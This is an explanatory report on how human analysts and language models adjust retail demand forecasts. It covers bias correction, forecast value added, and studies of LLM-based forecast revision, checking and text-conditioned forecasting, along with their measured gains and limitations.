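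For the manufacturers' increases, the correction cut the MAPE from 42.5% to 32.9%, almost the same as for the system's unadjusted forecasts. The median percentage error was 18.9% after correction, compared with 21.0% for the system and 21.7% for the analysts' uncorrected forecasts. So the analysts had some useful knowledge, and the correction recovered part of it. The manufacturers' decreases needed hardly any correction. The retailer's forecasts improved most, but much of that improvement came from converting the stock levels its staff had entered back into demand forecasts.

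*Forecast value added in demand planning*, the 2025 reanalysis of six studies, also supports correction. Adjusted forecasts performed better after a procedure removed bias from them.

Analysts may adjust forecasts differently once they know the software will correct them, which would weaken the method. Tests on past data cannot reveal this weakness, because the analysts in those data did not know that anyone would correct them. An analyst who learns that the software keeps only 60% of each increase can enter 83 extra tubs to get 50. If the retailer then re-estimates the weights, λ₂ falls and the analyst may exaggerate more. Other analysts may stop trying because a formula will change their work. Biases also change with training and experience, so old errors can be a poor guide to new ones.

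### Asking only for the adjustment

A retailer can ask an analyst how much the forecast should change to account for information the analyst has and the algorithm lacks, instead of asking the analyst to revise the whole forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) call this amount the private information adjustment in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. The algorithm then uses the adjustment as an input and calculates how much weight to give it.

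The advantage comes from people's inconsistency. A simplified version of the argument splits a person's whole forecast into four parts:

forecast = effect of public data + effect of private news + e₁ + e₂.

Here e₁ is the person's random error in reading the sales history and other public data, and e₂ is the random error in judging the private news. The algorithm already has the public data, so it can subtract the effect of that data from the person's forecast, but e₁ remains and obscures the private news. If the person reports only the adjustment, the report doesn't contain e₁.

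Suppose the effect of private news has a standard deviation of 20 tubs, the error from reading sales graphs inconsistently (e₁) has a standard deviation of 15, the error in judging the news (e₂) has a standard deviation of 10, and all three are unrelated. If the algorithm weights the answer optimally, its estimate of the news's effect has a typical error of 13.4 tubs when people are asked for a whole forecast and 8.9 tubs when they are asked for the adjustment. The two questions are equally good if people read sales graphs with perfect consistency, because e₁ is then zero. The choice of question also matters little if people are very bad at judging the news. If e₂ has a standard deviation of 30, the typical errors are 17.2 and 16.6 tubs.

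Ibrahim and colleagues proved that the gap behaves in this way and found support for it in controlled experiments. Their participants were students and workers recruited online, so how much experienced planners would benefit is unknown.

### Asking only whether an event is coming

Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, went a step further and discarded the analyst's number. In their Human-Guided Learning, the person flags an event and a regression estimates its effect:

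forecast = α₀ + α₁ × system forecast + α₂ × flag.

The flag is 1 if an event is coming and 0 otherwise, and the software re-estimates the coefficients each period. If α₀ is 0, α₁ is 1 and past fairs added 50 tubs on average, then α₂ is 50, and a flag raises a forecast from 100 tubs to 150. A related method, Integrative Judgment Learning, replaces the flag with the size of the person's adjustment, so α₂ becomes the weight on that adjustment.

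The patent application reprints the study, which began with a laboratory experiment on 353 American students. Each student forecast 30 periods of steadily rising sales with little noise. Before certain periods, the students received a message about an upcoming special event and the range of its likely effects. The table gives the average scaled error over ten event periods, after the students and the regressions had time to learn.

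| Method | What people supplied | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| Human-Guided Learning | Whether an event was coming | 0.31 |
| Integrative Judgment Learning | The event's effect, which a regression then weighted | 0.31 |
| Ordinary adjustment | A new forecast, after seeing the system's | 0.38 |
| Equal-weight average | Their own forecast | 0.43 |
| Effect added in full | The event's effect | 0.49 |
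| Correction for average past error | Their own forecast | 0.56 |

The set-up suited a flag because every event added between 35 and 47 units, and a model that always added 41 would have missed by no more than 6. In a second experiment, with 95 students, sales were noisier and events added from 35 to 95 units. Ordinary adjustments had a scaled error of 0.89, compared with 0.60 for flags and 0.47 for weighted numbers. When events differ a lot in size, discarding the person's estimate can evidently make forecasts less accurate.

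The researchers then tested both methods on data from a large retailer whose planners had adjusted machine-learning forecasts between February and September 2020. They trained the methods on the first ten weeks of data and scored the forecasts for the remaining weeks across about 73,000 combinations of product and store. The system's forecasts had a scaled error of 1.02. The planners' adjustments raised it to 1.04, while each new method lowered it to 0.96. Flags did better than weighted numbers for the two most common reasons for adjusting, discounts and phantom inventory, probably because the regression had the most examples of those.

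This is good evidence that the planners' numbers were a poor way to use what they knew, but it may overstate the value of their flags. The regression also adjusts the system's own forecast through α₀ and α₁. The study does not include a version of the regression without human input, so part of the gain could come from correcting a new system that was forecasting poorly during the pandemic. This could not happen in the laboratory, because the system's forecast was already ideal for ordinary periods.

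A regression elsewhere in the patent application strengthens the suspicion. On retail data for 121 products, it gave last week's sales a weight of 0.425 and the machine forecast a weight of 0.412. Either the machine forecast made too little use of recent sales, or it was made before last week's figure existed. The second possibility also matters for the field study, because that retailer prepared its forecasts several weeks ahead. If the researchers updated the regressions with sales up to the week before, their methods used information the retailer didn't have when it made its forecasts.

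The planners in the field study entered numbers as usual, and the researchers converted these into flags afterwards. Planners who knew that only the flag counted might use it more freely. A flag also can't provide an estimate for the first event of its kind. A supermarket whose road has never closed before must borrow an estimate from other stores or ask the analyst for a number.

### Finding the steps that do not help

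A company can use forecast value added (FVA) to check whichever rules it adopts. In the procedure Doherty describes, the company lists every step in its process, including a naïve forecast that repeats the latest sales, and saves the forecast after each one. When the sales are in, it calculates the error at each step and subtracts it from the error at the step before. The difference is the step's FVA, which is positive if the error fell.

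| Step | MAPE | FVA |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve forecast | 30% | |
| System | 24% | +6 points |
| Analyst | 29% | −5 points |
| Sales meeting | 25% | +4 points |

The analyst's step is the obvious one to drop. The meeting improves the forecast only by reversing most of the analyst's damage, and the final forecast is still worse than the system's. Once the analyst stops making changes, the meeting may have nothing left to correct. A company should therefore measure accuracy again after removing a step, and compare the final forecast with the system's as well as each step with the previous one.

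The naïve forecast, which repeats the latest sales, is included to test the software. At the British retailer, the system forecasts that staff adjusted were less accurate than naïve ones, and better rules for analysts would not have improved the software. The system's MAPE was 32.1% for the forecasts that staff raised and 40.9% for those they lowered, compared with 27.6% and 24.5% for the naïve forecast.

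Michael Gilliland, whose 2010 book brought FVA to a wide audience, warns against judging anyone on a single period, because FVA can be high or low by chance. Doherty argues that FVA rewards accuracy when a business needs profit, and that a department scored on it will make unnecessary changes to look useful. He would have companies use probabilistic forecasts instead and judge decisions by their financial results. Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, which sells supply chain optimisation based on such forecasts. Lokad hosted a debate in 2025 between its founder and Jeff Baker, an MIT lecturer who defends FVA.

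The objection can still be right despite the commercial interest. In the later car-parts trial, merchants raised profit on high-margin established products without making forecasts for established products more accurate on average. An unweighted FVA would have missed that gain. In the practitioners' journal Foresight (2025), Robette and Warembourg use simulated decisions to identify the products whose forecasts are worth improving. Greater accuracy can also bring financial gains. In the same issue, the online furniture retailer Wayfair reports that a new forecasting system reduced error and bias, with a financial effect in the tens of millions of dollars.

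Gilliland says that a step with positive FVA may not be worth keeping, and asks whether one percentage point of accuracy justifies hiring an analyst to review every forecast. The method doesn't require a percentage error. A company can instead feed the forecasts from before and after a step into the same ordering rule, and compare the cost of missed sales and leftover stock. If an analyst earns £20 an hour and spends three minutes on a forecast, the review costs £1. Correctly removing five surplus tubs, at 10p each, saves only 50p, so that review loses money even though it improved the forecast. A review that prevents one missed sale saves £1.90, which covers its cost.

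## Can language models take over the analyst's adjustments?

Language models can turn a written plan into a sensible change to a forecast, but the gains measured in retail so far are small. At the Chinese retailer JD, a new forecasting system was 19.4% more accurate than the old one with text input and 18.0% more accurate without it. A travel company's system cut holiday errors much further, but largely by copying the previous year's holiday. None of the recent studies compared its system with working analysts.

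### From a message to a number

Suppose the supermarket hears that the school fair has moved from 13 June to 20 June and that the school now expects 600 visitors instead of 400. If 400 visitors add 10 tubs to a normal Saturday's 20, the forecast for 13 June should fall from 30 tubs to 20, and the forecast for 20 June should rise from 20 to about 35. A language model can adjust the right products on the right dates and in the right direction, but still get the size of the adjustments wrong.

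*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could first explain how a text should change a forecast, and then apply that explanation when making the forecast. It used 71 tasks from seven fields, including retail, in which past data alone are not enough for a good forecast. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. In 75% of tasks, they explained the effect correctly and at least halved the error in the part of the forecast that the text affected. In some other tasks, they explained the effect correctly but failed to apply it, which the researchers call the "execution gap". The smallest models mostly failed at the explanation.

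There are three main ways to use a language model for this work. It can revise a finished forecast, as an analyst does. It can check forecasts and flag bad ones for someone else to correct. Or the forecasting model itself can take text as an input alongside past sales.

In an early comparison with people, *Human vs Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (August 2023) gave 123 business students and five language models, all now long out of date, the same information on 24 food products: past sales, a statistical forecast, whether a promotion was coming, and whether competitors' activity would help or hurt sales. ChatGPT-3.5's average percentage error was 14.8 points higher than the students', and Llama 2's was 9.2 points higher. ChatGPT-4's was 0.7 points higher, which was not significant. With so few forecasts per model, ChatGPT-4's true error could have been anywhere from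 about 4 points lower than the students' to 6 points higher.

### Revising a finished forecast

Ashok and colleagues also gave language models a finished forecast and asked them to change only what the text affected. GPT-5.2's error score was 0.271 when it forecast from scratch and ranged from 0.167 to 0.285 when it corrected other models' forecasts, depending on the starting forecast and the method of correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better from scratch. The foundation model Chronos scored 0.492 without the text. The texts in this benchmark are clear and relevant, which a message from a sales team may not be.

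Researchers at Amazon worked on a narrower problem. An existing neural network expected the Christmas peak, when many products sell more, but missed the surges before Easter and Mother's Day, which affect only a few. Analysts had to find those products and raise their forecasts by hand. Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMForecaster*, trained a language model to do this from each product's title, description, price and existing forecast. It estimates λ, the logarithm of actual demand divided by the existing forecast, so that

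adjusted forecast = e^λ × existing forecast.

If the network forecasts 100 chocolate eggs for Easter week and λ is 0.69, the adjusted forecast is 200.

In a test of forecasts made 12 weeks ahead, the trained versions improved the error score for holiday products by between 0.1 and 1.05 percentage points. The same language model without this training made almost no difference. These figures are averages over 48 weeks, so they probably understate the gain in the holiday weeks. But the researchers chose the test products by searching for the holiday's name in the title or description, so a simple keyword indicator combined with the holiday's date might have achieved much of the same gain. The comparison did not include such an indicator.

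### Trip.com's restricted edits

A language model that can rewrite a forecast freely may also overwrite good figures without leaving a record. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, describe a system at the Chinese travel company Trip.com that prevents this. The foundation model TimesFM makes the baseline forecast from past sales. The system puts it in a table with columns for the date, actual sales, the baseline and the final forecast. The language model can change only the final forecast, and only in four ways:

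- copy the baseline into the final column;
- multiply, add to or cap the values over a range of dates;
- replace the values on particular dates;
- apply a list of such changes prepared for several events.

Before changing a forecast, the model looks up the holiday calendar, sales in the same period of earlier years, and notes on past errors. Its instructions require it to record its evidence and a confidence level, and not to adjust for an event the baseline already includes. These rules would also help human analysts, because they guard against counting an event twice, and the saved baseline makes it possible to calculate forecast value added.

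Liao and colleagues tested the system on daily ticket sales for one busy air route in China. The table gives the average percentage error. They supplied Prophet, a standard forecasting program, with holiday dates, but TimesFM had no holiday data.

| Period | Language model's revision | Prophet | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Festival, forecast on 1 February 2026 | 32.8% | 156.0% | 262.8% |
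| *Forecast on 31 December 2025:* | | | |
| New Year | 4.7% | 38.7% | 51.5% |
| Spring Festival | 29.8% | 167.5% | 241.9% |
| Qingming Festival | 28.7% | 31.4% | 52.8% |
| Labour Day | 12.2% | 37.6% | 103.2% |
| All 126 days | 18.9% | 27.3% | 38.1% |

The Spring Festival percentages are high partly because ticket sales on this route collapse during the holiday. But the ranking is similar by average absolute error in the first test, where the revised forecast's error was 80% lower than Prophet's and 88% lower than TimesFM's. Over all 126 days of the longer test, the revised forecast and Prophet had almost the same average absolute error.

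According to the evidence log, the improvement came from reusing the previous year's sales. The language model matched the 2026 Spring Festival to the 2025 festival by the lunar calendar, then entered the 2025 sales day by day. A spreadsheet formula could do the same, but the study had no benchmark that copied last year's holiday. The result is therefore good evidence that the system can find the right comparison, but weak evidence that it can judge the size of an effect.

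In the longer test, the model scaled the 2025 figures to the new normal level, which avoided the usual weakness of copying past sales. Its Spring Festival forecast was slightly more accurate, although it was made a month earlier. For New Year, the model multiplied the baseline by 0.6, the ratio of sales on 1 January 2025 to sales the next day. That worked well, but a ratio from one pair of days could easily have been wrong, and a supermarket can't judge from a case study of one air route how often such an estimate fails.

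### Learning from past mistakes

Once the actual sales are known, the Trip.com system compares them with its forecast and stores a short lesson for next time. In one of two ordinary test weeks, using these lessons raised the percentage error from 12.4% to 13.2%. In the other, it cut the error from 8.0% to 5.2%. Before the week in which the lessons helped, sales had exceeded the baseline by 2.5% and then by 18%, so the lesson was to forecast higher. If sales had then fallen back, the same lesson would have made the forecast worse, as happens to an analyst who chases the latest figure.

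It is also hard to tell from a forecast error which adjustment was wrong. Suppose the baseline forecast is 100 tubs for a rainy day with a promotion. The model adds 40 for the promotion and subtracts 20 for the rain, so it forecasts 120, but the store sells 140. Either the promotion added 60 tubs or the rain made no difference, and a model that stores the wrong explanation will misjudge the next promotion on a dry day.

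*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to adjust forecasts from Chronos-2. The model rates the expected effect of each outside signal on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, then converts the ratings into a numerical change to the forecast. Once the outcome is known, it reconsiders its judgement by generating four alternative sets of ratings and working out the change each would have produced. The system stores the set whose change would have been closest to the one needed, provided it would have improved the forecast. The researchers acknowledge that the stored ratings may still misstate the true causes.

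JudgeCast cut the average absolute error of Chronos-2 by 8.7% on daily sales at ten Rossmann stores. Rating the signals without any memory raised the error by 5.7%. Storing the original judgements whenever they had helped, without considering alternatives, raised it by 24%. A record of past successes can therefore make a language model's adjustments much worse if nobody checks why those judgements helped. On Walmart's M5 data, JudgeCast reduced the error by only 0.6%.

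In the Rossmann comparison, Chronos-2 had no access to the promotion calendar that JudgeCast used. Kwon and colleagues made a fairer comparison using electricity prices in the Nordic countries and Germany, where Chronos-2 was clearly more accurate than JudgeCast when it received the signals directly. JudgeCast was more accurate when they shifted one of the signals by 12 hours. For a retailer, this suggests entering a reliable promotion calendar directly into the forecasting model, and considering a language model where the dates are doubtful.

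JudgeCast failed in three ways in a further set of American electricity prices:

- it moved the forecast in the wrong direction;
- it changed a forecast that was already accurate;
- it kept correcting in one direction after the need had reversed.

Analysts also make the first two mistakes. In retail, the last mistake would be raising the forecast for both a promotion and the week after it, when sales often dip. Nobody has yet analysed how common these mistakes are in retail.

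### Checking forecasts instead of changing them

A language model that only flags suspicious forecasts can do less damage, since a person decides what to change. Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Forecast Critic*, showed language models a graph of past values and a forecast and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. Half of the 500 artificial examples contained a deliberate fault, such as a false peak or a wrong trend. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.88, against 0.97 for a human expert. The F1 score combines the share of faults found with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

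When the researchers then added the dates of past and future promotions, the best score was 0.84. Every model had the most difficulty when a product had responded to past promotions but the forecast had no peak for the next one. This is one of the faults a retailer would most want to catch, because it leaves shelves empty during a promotion.

A score from a test in which half the forecasts are bad is also a poor guide to the workload in a company where few are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 forecasts are bad, and the checker correctly classifies 88% of the bad forecasts and 88% of the good ones. It would flag 88 bad forecasts and 1,188 good ones, so only 7% of its flags would be right. At three minutes per flag, an analyst would need 64 hours to review them.

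The models flagged from 2% to almost 40% of 1,000 real forecasts for M5 products, even though the researchers had told them to flag only obvious errors. The median error of flagged forecasts was 17% to 74% higher than that of the others, depending on the model. However, some products are harder to predict, and flagging their forecasts would produce the same result even if nobody could improve them. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet objected that a forecast did not capture the volatility of past sales. That would be a fair criticism of a forecast range that is too narrow, but a central forecast for a noisy product can reasonably be flat.

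### A forecasting model that reads plans

In JD's TimeHF 2.0, a language model converts a user's description of a plan into a numerical representation. The description might say that a campaign starts with a five-day lead-in, runs for a week and then tails off. A separate forecasting model combines the representation with the product's sales history for the dates concerned and produces the forecast. Training on actual sales determines how much a given kind of plan should change the forecast. The user can revise the text and get a new forecast without retraining either model. This resembles the method in which an analyst flags an event and a regression estimates its effect, but text can hold much more detail than a flag.

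Han and colleagues tested the system on 200,000 SKUs between January and September 2026. They defined accuracy as 100% minus the wMAPE. The table shows how much more accurate several versions of the system were than JD's older neural network at the distribution-centre level.

| Version | Daily sales | Total over planning period |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 19.4% | 19.0% |
| Without text | 18.0% | 17.7% |
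| Without sales from other regions | 17.9% | 17.0% |
| Without campaign schedules, weather and other structured data | 17.3% | 16.0% |

If the older network's accuracy was 60%, the complete system would have a wMAPE of about 28.3%, compared with 29.2% without text, so the text would reduce error by roughly 3%. This is an average over all products, and the gain may be larger for products with an unusual plan. But the text also includes background on the product and its recent sales, so the plans may not account for the whole gain.

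Three published examples suggest that the text helps more with the timing of a rise than with its size. When users added or revised a plan, the forecast rose in roughly the right period, but it missed the daily peaks of one campaign and underestimated the main peak of another.

### Which human errors come back

Language models learn from human writing, and some make some of the same forecasting errors as people. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) repeats a forecasting game first played by people and finds that a language model overreacted to recent values in the same pattern. When the series varied at random, every additional 10 units the model added to its forecast made it about 4.6 units too high on average. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro largely avoided this bias when forecasting one step ahead, but not further ahead, and many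 retail forecasts are for several weeks ahead.

The same habit can affect orders. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand in up to 100% of cases after a large error, while people usually left theirs unchanged. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) combines language models with a standard ordering algorithm, which is probably a better way to use the models. The algorithm alone did best when demand varied around a steady level, but methods that included a language model did best when demand shifted or followed a trend. These methods could also use general knowledge, such as when people buy swimwear.

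A model that revises a finished forecast may also stay too close to it, as the students did with promotions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites studies that found less of this anchoring in larger or reasoning models, but also one in which it persisted in stronger GPT models.

Having an analyst approve the model's changes is only a partial safeguard. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* that advice from language models made people's answers more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence.

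Other human errors are easier to remove. A language model does not get tired after 500 forecasts or make changes to look busy, and the software around it can require a recorded reason for each change. It has no sales target, but its input may include messages from people who do. If a sales team calls every promotion the biggest of the year, a model without a record of past promotions may accept the claim. A system trained on both messages and sales, like JD's, could learn to give such claims less weight. None of these systems can use information from a phone call if nobody wrote it down.

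### Tests on events the model could not have seen

A language model asked to forecast toilet paper sales for March 2020 may have been trained on reports of the panic buying. Telling it to ignore later events does not reliably solve this, so it should be tested on events that happened after its training data ends. Tests of recent systems vary widely in how well they meet this condition.

| Study | Test data | Could the language model have seen the outcomes? |
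|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, retail tests | Rossmann, up to July 2015, and M5 | Yes, both are public and older than the model |
| Bhan and colleagues, real forecasts | M5 | Yes, though it only judged graphs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Online retail, May 2023 to March 2024 | No, the model and its training data are older |
| Liao and colleagues | One air route, January to May 2026 | Very unlikely, since these are recent company data |
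| Han and colleagues | JD, January to September 2026 | Very unlikely, since the system ran alongside live operations |

A result can still be valid when the test data are old enough for the model to have seen them in training. Four other methods in the JudgeCast study also used GPT-5 mini to forecast Rossmann's sales, and their average errors were 61% to 124% higher than Chronos-2's. If the model had memorised the sales figures, these methods should have done much better.

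The two retail tests on later events, at Amazon and JD, are therefore the most reliable evidence, and both found modest gains. Neither included analysts, and the 2023 experiment with people used students and obsolete models. A retailer could fill this gap by saving each message about a coming event and, before the outcome is known, having an analyst and a language model each use it to propose a change to the same promotion-aware forecast.
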